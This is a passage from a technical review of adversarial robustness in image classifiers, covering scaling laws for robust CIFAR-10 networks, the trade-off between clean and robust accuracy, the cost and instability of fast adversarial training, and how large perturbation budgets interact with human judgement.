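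That curve can't show what would happen with unlimited data or perfect images, so Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an explicit formula. With their constants and F for the FID, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither size and reaches its minimum of 0.48 with perfect images. The loss, L, combines performance on clean and attacked images, so the group fitted a straight line to their results to convert it to accuracy under attack: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

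They fitted the first five constants to 40 runs on the best images and the two quality exponents to runs on three other image sets. The formula then predicted the results on two sets they had not used for fitting. The formula did poorly when they included the worst images, so they fitted a third, more complicated one that accounts for earlier overfitting on poor data.

The law was immediately useful. All three methods implied that the previous record holder, the 267-million-weight network of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training data. A 79-million-weight network trained on more images with the same amount of computation reached 71.59%. Another, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%. The new record network, with 366 million weights, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. It trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct, with one real photograph for every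 seven synthetic images.

For that network, the formula gives a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of 73.6%, close to what the network achieved. The same formula can be used to estimate how much each kind of improvement could still add.

| Change to the record network's training | Fall in loss | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An unlimited number of weights | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| An unlimited number of images of the same quality | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
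| Perfect images as well | 0.081 | 6.1 points |

All three together bring accuracy to just under 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues reported. People scored close to that in the group's small test on attacked images, where some perturbations had changed what the picture seemed to show.

Getting near the plateau would take an impractical amount of computation. Because the exponents are so small, doubling the network adds about 0.7 of a point and doubling the number of images about 0.8. Halving the first two terms would add five points, but it would take a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited real CIFAR-10 images. That is some 700 million times the computation behind the record network, and it would take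 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time roughly 3,000 years. By the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network of about three trillion weights on some 45 trillion images.

### How far to trust the plateau

The record run used about 10²¹ operations, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extends the curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the evidence. The height of the plateau also depends on the shape of the formula. The third version puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which by the same conversion means a ceiling of about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues noted that they had studied one family of networks on one dataset, and that others should test their scaling findings more broadly.

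The scaling law describes one way of training, and a better one would have different constants. If the 1.57 points from MeanSparse hold up, they about equal the gain from doubling both the network and the dataset, which would take four times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly called for more efficient training algorithms and better architectures instead of more scale. Their results are best read as strong evidence that scaling up the 2023 and 2024 recipe will not reach 89%, but they provide only weak evidence about what other recipes could do.

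On CIFAR-10, the largest part of the gain seems to have come from data, which the 2017 advice to use larger networks and stronger training attacks left out. Size did little on its own, as the small gain from the MIT group's wider network had already shown. A network less than a third the size of the 2023 record holder beat it by training on more images. The training attack hardly changed, from seven steps of 2/255 in 2017 to ten steps of 2/255 in 2024.

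ImageNet may be different. RobustBench lists 29 of its 30 ImageNet networks as using no additional training data, so the rise from 27.6% to 62.12% must be due more to newer architectures and better training. ImageNet already has more than a million labelled images, so there is less need for synthetic ones.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to explain the remaining gap in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March 2026. They consider every possible input that a network assigns to a class, say "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. Most of these inputs look nothing like cats. They claim that the set extends in far too many directions, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

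Counting directions requires a measure of dimension. One that they used, the participation ratio, starts from the variance of a set of images along each of its principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure of dimension is 3 if the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in others. If the variances are 90, 5 and 5, it is about 1.2, since nearly all the variation lies along one line. The real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a dimension of about 10. To sample images that a network classifies as cats, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, followed the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped when it passed 90%. For an ordinary, non-robust network, these images had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and they still looked like noise.

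Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels as cats exponentially many inputs that no person would, hence the name. If the cat region fills almost the whole space of images, then any picture of a dog is close to some point in it, and an attacker needs to change the picture only slightly to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified case, where the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The main part of the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, that is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060. A second term, which depends on the ellipsoid's size, adds to this. They reported that the total falls from about 500 to about 50.

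If the claim is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional class regions, and those regions should be further away. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, with robust accuracy from 0% to above 70%. The most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250, far below 3,060 but still 25 times that of real images. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise for every class, while the horse, dog and deer samples from Peng and colleagues' network, at 71%, were recognisable. Those three classes had dimensions of 140, 133 and 80.

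Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet, where the region for a class in an ordinary network occupied more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. They also suggested that synthetic data helps because it pulls the network's representation of a class towards the real distribution of images.

The evidence that dimension causes the weakness is more limited than the title suggests. Only the ellipsoid calculation is causal. The rest is correlation among networks, none of which had been trained to lower its dimension. Something else that changes with robustness could explain the correlation, and confidence is an obvious candidate. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A region defined by a fixed 90% confidence threshold excludes most real cats in a robust network but includes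 most of them in an ordinary one, so lower confidence alone might shrink the region.

The two predictions are also not fully independent, because both measurements start from the same random noise. If a tiny change makes an ordinary network 90% sure of "cat", the resulting samples are still almost identical to the starting noise images. Random noise fills every dimension by construction, so the short distance and the high dimension have the same cause. However, distances measured from real photographs closely followed those measured from noise, which supports the paper's case.

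Distances of this size are a poor guide to which test images an attacker can get misclassified. For the class regions of lowest dimension, the average squared distance from a random point was about 600, while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of at most about 3. Such an attacker still fools the best networks on a quarter of test images, because it only has to push an image across the nearest class boundary, which takes far less than 90% confidence in the wrong class.

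The measurements also have gaps. Some of the dimension estimates are lower bounds, and the sampling failed for two combinations of network and class, one of which involved the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The study also left out networks that mask their gradients. The most direct test would be to train a network so that its class regions have fewer dimensions and see whether it becomes harder to attack.

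## What does robustness cost in ordinary accuracy and computation?

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and with PGD training. It classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, which made its error rate more than two and a half times as high. On MNIST, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

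Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Under 20-step PGD, the ordinary network kept 3.5% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 45.8%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 16% of the images. A successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower that threshold. Still, few systems face attacks on 16% of their inputs, so it matters whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is avoidable.

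### A problem with a provable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training on full datasets lowered accuracy on clean images, even when they mixed clean images into each training batch. When they trained on few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as they added images. Some benefit might be expected, because adversarial training supplies altered copies of the training images, and adding altered copies is a standard way to help a network generalise.

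To explain it, they constructed an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- A large number d of weak features. Each is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

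An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can hardly affect the strong one, whose value is +1 or −1. But the same change moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, the other class's mean. Classifying by the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more is at most

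pδ / (1 − p)

The bound comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree, for instance a strong feature of +1 with weak features that indicate −1. Without an attacker, such an input nearly always belongs to class −1 and has the wrong strong feature, as 5% of that class does. Under attack, 95% of class +1 looks the same, because the attacker has flipped the weak features and left the strong one alone. The classifier sees only the input, so it must treat both cases alike. If it follows the strong feature in 20% of these conflicts, it loses 1 point of clean accuracy (20% of 5%) and keeps 19 points under attack (20% of 95%).

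A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, and adversarial training finds this solution for linear classifiers. More data doesn't help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution. In the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, by contrast, enough data made the classifier robust.

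Photographs may not resemble this problem. Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels made it more accurate and less robust. These results match the theory, but the task is very simple.

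### Learning from mislabelled images

Four of the same researchers looked for brittle features of this kind in photographs, using a five-step experiment reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
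3. Give the altered image the label "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, with ordinary training.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Nearly all the labels in the new set look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained on them classified 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing.

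In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled each class as one fixed other class, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would classify real dogs as cats. The network trained on it still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On a reduced ImageNet with a few broad animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version of the experiment and 64.4% in the harder one, compared with 96.6% after training on the original images.

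The perturbations were almost the only useful link between the images and their new labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues called these useful but easily reversed patterns non-robust features, and Mądry, one of the group, also described them in his later talk. Different networks probably learn similar ones, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. In a test with five architectures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the mislabelled images. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), whose title contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' slogan, calls this a good explanation of why adversarial examples exist and transfer.

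They also tried the reverse. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the two produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of a PGD-trained network. The resulting images contain mainly the patterns that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images, without adversarial examples, produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness.

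If this account is right, PGD training loses accuracy because it stops the network from using helpful patterns. But the experiments don't show that the network needs those patterns. The patterns may only duplicate information available from ears and tails, so a better-trained network could do without them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves described a problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. They also noted that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that don't work through such patterns.

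### TRADES and the price of each point

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance between the two kinds of accuracy adjustable. They started by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Here is the split for the 2017 pair of networks under 20-step PGD.

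| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| PGD | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |

PGD training removed about 50 points of boundary error and added about 8 points of clean error. But its loss doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer can't choose how much of one to accept for the other. Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss with a separate term for each, and called the method TRADES:

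loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image x, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over every perturbed version x′ within the budget. The first term is small when the network classifies the clean image correctly. The second is small when the network gives nearly the same output for clean and perturbed images, whether or not that output is right. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

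An attack much like PGD finds x′. It starts slightly away from the image, because the two outputs are identical at the image itself and the gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with different weights and tested each version with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
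| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

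TRADES also showed that the 2017 method lost some accuracy unnecessarily. With a weight of 1 and the MIT group's wide architecture, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the group's released network. Raising the weight to 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Each method has its own trade-off curve, and a better method can improve both numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that also learns from unlabelled images, much as Carmon and colleagues' network did.

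Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with an extreme example. They divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right without an attacker, but always wrong against one who can shift each number by up to ε, because that is enough to move any number into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attacker. The trade-off arises here because the classes are closer together than the distance the attacker can move a number.

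### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real datasets. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images in two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Usual budget in their tests | Smallest distance between classes |
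|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The closest pair in CIFAR-10 is almost seven times the budget apart. Even if an attacker moved both images towards each other by the full budget, they would still be 0.15 apart.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart and the attacker's budget is at most r. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is within r of the original but more than r from every member of any other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The scores behind this classifier also change only gradually as the image changes. Yang and colleagues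 call this property local Lipschitzness, and they found it in the more robust networks.

They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the artificial problem overlap, and that the bound applies only to budgets that are large compared with the distance between the class averages. In the image datasets, the usual budgets are much smaller than the distances between classes.

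Their experiments support this. The MIT group had seen a gap between training and test images in robust accuracy, and these experiments found one in clean accuracy too. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the clean test images, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell only 6 points from training to test. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy mostly on new images, which suggests a failure to generalise.

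To test this, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, close to an ordinary network's 96.7%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10. It raised both accuracies for TRADES, but for PGD training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. The most accurate robust network on CIFAR-10 was still 7 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network.

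The distance measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Two images are far apart in L∞ distance if they differ greatly in a single value, and two photographs with 3,072 values each will almost always differ by at least 0.2 in one of them. A finite sample from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off there is certain. With the values used above, two examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature, compared with a budget of 0.06. Gaps between the images in a dataset therefore don't prove that there are gaps between all the images that could occur.

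Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem is about the full distribution, while they measured only a sample. Their ideal classifier also requires every possible member of each class, whereas a real classifier has only the training images. The training image with the most similar pixels to a new image often belongs to a different class.

### What would settle the dispute?

The disagreement is about whether brittle patterns contain information that robust ones lack. A single network that matched the best ordinary network on clean images and stayed accurate under attack at a given perturbation budget would refute an inherent trade-off at that budget. Failing to find such a network is much weaker evidence for a trade-off, because the training method could always be the cause.

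Researchers could learn more by training the same architecture both ordinarily and adversarially on the same images, then repeating this with more and more images. In the artificial problem, the gap in clean accuracy stays at about 5 points however much data there is. If the gap on real images comes from overfitting, it should shrink towards zero as the number of images grows.

Human vision may show that most of a network's accuracy is compatible with robustness, since changes of 8/255 rarely trouble people. But it may not show that all of it is. Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

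Results since 2017 support Yang and colleagues' position on much of the original loss of accuracy. The current CIFAR-10 leader has 93.6% clean accuracy, 6 points more than the 2017 network, and its robust accuracy is 31 points higher under the same test. Both gains came largely from synthetic training images. But an ordinary network of the leader's size, trained on the same images, would probably also beat the 95.2% that an ordinary network reached in 2017, so robustness may still reduce clean accuracy by more than the 1.6 points between 93.6% and 95.2%.

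### The gap across 186 networks

Most papers on robust networks don't report how accurate an ordinary version would be. Bunzel tried to estimate this for all 186 networks on RobustBench as of July 2026 by comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of several ordinary networks. The comparison with an ordinary network of the same architecture is the best measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

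| Track | Average clean accuracy | Gap to matched network | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The average gap to a matched network is thus between 3.5 and 17.5 points, but for about half of the matches Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the architecture and used a related one instead. These substitutes seem to be wrong on CIFAR-100. The leading network there has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, the figure he uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. His reference for a similar but smaller network on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%, which would make the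 leading network's gap about 5.6 points. The 17.5 is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 from exact matches is more reliable, although it rests on only ten networks.

Other choices in the benchmark make the loss of accuracy look smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra training data, while the reference figures come from architecture papers and public code collections that mostly relied on the standard training set. For ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes, not the improved ones now available. Some chart captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the table is over 87%.

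The most robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.90 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network of any kind, which has 99.5% accuracy, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. This is not a matched comparison, because nobody has published the accuracy of the robust network's architecture with ordinary training. But it is the relevant comparison for a user who could choose either network.

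If the best ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one now makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images, down from 16% for the 2017 pair. Seven percent is still a lot for most systems. Yang and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car, which mostly sees ordinary street signs, and warned that designers might choose the more accurate network and give up robustness.

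The loss in ordinary accuracy varies widely with the task and the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 with the small L2 budget, the leading network has 95.51% clean accuracy, slightly more than its stand-in reference. At 8/255, the smallest gap to the best ordinary network is 4.27 points, achieved by MixedNUTS, a system that combines the answers of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

### The cost of training

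Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and an ordinary weight update takes one such pair. The MIT group used 7 PGD steps per update on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so its training took about 8 times as much computation as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and about 41 times as much on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Once trained, a robust network needs no extra computation to classify an image unless it is also larger.

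In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" adversarial training, which avoids most of this added computation. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra work. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describe the method as reusing this gradient information and replaying each batch of images several times, so that the perturbation builds up over several steps much as it does in PGD. If training replays each batch eight times but makes one-eighth as many passes through the dataset, it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

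In 2020 Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM training, despite its poor record, but started each attack from a random point within the budget. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a newer fast method, credits them with showing that this can make one-step training work. Each weight update then takes two pairs of forward and backward passes instead of eight.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a plain FGSM training run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% during a single pass through the data. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, and clean accuracy typically stays high too, so a developer who tracks only those two numbers would miss the failure. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues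 described, by contrast, affects multi-step training and sets in gradually.

The collapse looks like the gradient masking that one-step training had produced in 2016 and 2017. Recent work tries to explain why it happens so abruptly and how to prevent it:

- The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to what it calls abnormal adversarial examples, images on which the attack step lowers the loss when it should raise it. A few of them appear before the collapse. Training with an added penalty that discourages them prevented the collapse in the thesis's experiments, at negligible extra cost.
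- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a chosen answer. On this view, the network learns to recognise the attack's own perturbation as a trigger. The attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label, so it can give that label away. Mądry and colleagues had described a related effect in 2017, in which a network did better on images altered by a weak attack than on the originals.
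- The 2026 study of weight drift saved the network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights, to watch the collapse up close. It attributes the collapse to a gradual drift of the weights in a direction that doesn't show up in the training loss.

The best-known remedies for catastrophic overfitting change the random start. N-FGSM draws noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. Others adapt the size of the attack step, or start the attack from perturbations found earlier in training. The number of remedies suggests that none has solved the problem, and *FastAT Benchmark* still described it as a central obstacle in April 2026.

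A simple safeguard is to run a short multi-step attack on held-out images after each pass through the data and keep the last version of the network that still resisted it. This detects the collapse but doesn't prevent it, so the developer may have to stop training early. The networks behind the 2024 scaling study avoided the risk by training with ten PGD steps, which took roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

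## How small are the perturbations, and what happens when they grow?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces accuracy and takes extra computation in order to resist changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker with this budget can change a mid-grey 128 to anything from 120 to 136. The table compares the three standard L∞ budgets.

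| Dataset | Budget | Share of the pixel range | What a value of 128 can become | Largest possible L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 30% | 52 to 204 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.6% | 124 to 132 | 6.1 |

A change of 4/255 is hard to see in a photograph, while one of 8/255 can show up as faint grain. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the perturbations in recent papers, including the MIT group's, were usually large enough to notice. On MNIST the change is easy to see, since the black background can brighten from 0 to 76 and the white strokes can darken from 255 to 179. The digit stays legible because the two still differ by about 100 levels.

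Most photographs have some areas of low contrast. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase the boundary between two areas that differ by 16 levels or less, which may be all that separates a grey cat from a grey sofa.

### Where the numbers came from

Mądry and colleagues didn't base their perturbation budgets on any test of human vision. They gave no reason for using 0.3 on MNIST, and used 0.1 when they studied the effect of network size. On CIFAR-10 they tried 2/255 and 8/255, and kept the larger because it gave a stronger adversary and showed the non-linearity of the loss more clearly.

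The 2017 paper did not cover ImageNet. RobustBench's ImageNet budget, 4/255, is smaller than the 8/255 and 16/256 that other researchers tried on that dataset in 2016 and 2017. It is still demanding because an ImageNet image has many more values than a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 makes a total change 3.5 times as large, in L2 norm, as changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

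The standard budgets are therefore conventions. Keeping them fixed has made results from different years comparable, but 8/255 does not mark the point where perturbations start to fool people or the largest change a real attacker would make.

### Accuracy at larger budgets

The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports how PGD training performs at four perturbation budgets. The experiments come from *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024, first presented in 2023), in which Lin, Yu and Liu trained a fairly small network for 30 passes through the data. They used ten PGD steps per update, or twenty at the largest budget, and averaged the results over three runs.

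| Budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD with 10 restarts | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.55% | 50.67% | 46.95% | 23.78% |
| 12/255 | 72.37% | 38.60% | 33.30% | 15.61% |
| 16/255 | 67.20% | 29.34% | 22.29% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 34.70% | 16.10% | 11.48% | 4.13% |

Lin and colleagues must have trained a new network for each budget, because clean accuracy in the table falls from 80.55% to 34.70%, and a single network has only one clean accuracy. The table thus shows what the method can achieve when the defender knows the attacker's budget in advance. A network trained at 8/255 and attacked at 16/255 would probably do worse than the 22% in the table, because its training included no changes that large.

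At 32/255, the trained network is almost useless. Its accuracy is only 1.5 points higher than that of a program that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat", which is right 10% of the time under any attack. Yet 32/255 is only an eighth of the pixel range, less than half the perturbation that the MIT group's MNIST network withstood.

PGD also becomes a less reliable test as the perturbation budget grows. It overstates robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack by about 8% at 8/255 and by 40% at 32/255.

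Better networks would raise all these numbers, but the sources don't show by how much. The RobustBench leader is 28 points ahead of this network at 8/255. The leaderboard has no L∞ track above that budget, so it can't show whether the gains since 2017 extend to larger perturbations.

Faster training methods fail at smaller perturbations. One-step training from a random start reached 46.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but catastrophic overfitting reduced this to 0% at 12/255 and above. On a larger network, it collapsed even at 8/255. Lin and colleagues prevented the collapse at all four perturbation sizes by penalizing abnormal adversarial examples, but at 32/255 their best version had only 8.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than always predicting the same class would achieve.

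### Why not train for larger changes?

A large enough perturbation changes what a picture shows. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, but the problem starts at smaller budgets. Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, or 54/255. An image halfway between them is 27/255 from each, so an attacker with a budget of 32/255 can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can then label both correctly. On MNIST, the image halfway between the closest such pair is 0.37 from each.

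Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes that fit the budget but alter what a person sees. The result is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, an image whose true answer has changed while the network's answer has not, and they called it an invariance adversarial example. They made such images from MNIST digits as follows:

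1. Take a test digit, say a 3.
2. Search the digits of every other class for the one closest to it, allowing small rotations and shifts, which don't change what a digit is.
3. Use the match to alter the original within the budget. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, they split the difference between the two digits into clusters and applied only some of them.
4. Show the result to several people. The attack succeeds if more than 70% of them agree on a new digit.

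They made 100 images with each automated attack, and also altered some by hand.

| Attack | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| No change | 0% |
| L∞, 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| Few pixels changed (L0), automated | 55% |

They then tested a network with a proof that it classifies 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the automatically generated images at that budget and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep labeling a 3 as "3" after any change within the budget, even one that made it look like a 5 to people.

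This problem also affects the MNIST result from 2017. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the MIT group's network keeps 88% accuracy under the strongest known attack, while people can be led to see a different digit in about 26% of images. If both figures hold for the whole test set, at least 14% of the images fall into both groups. For those images, the network would keep its original answers even after someone had turned them into other digits, and the benchmark would count that as success.

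Tramèr and colleagues argued that no budget avoids both kinds of error, because pixel distance does not match human judgement. In one of their ImageNet examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird in place. A network that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that doesn't may be fooled by a change that leaves the bird intact. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance that always matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since it would let anyone label a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

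Their experiments use only MNIST, which they chose because it was the one image dataset where networks had become robust to sizeable changes. They expected the conflict to appear on harder datasets once networks improved on them.

### People looking at attacked photographs

By 2024 the problem had reached CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget. AutoAttack had fooled the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images, marking each guess as low or high confidence, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions.

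The three people correctly labeled about 64% of the images on which the attack fooled the network. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, so the group estimated that roughly 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

A stricter count gives a lower figure of 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues treated an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images the attack was deceptive, meaning that most of the labellers and the network gave the same wrong answer. In the rest, no class was clear.

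The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. The team members were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean images, or near 89%, so they would have misread almost 300 of the 2,629 images without any attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to make out.

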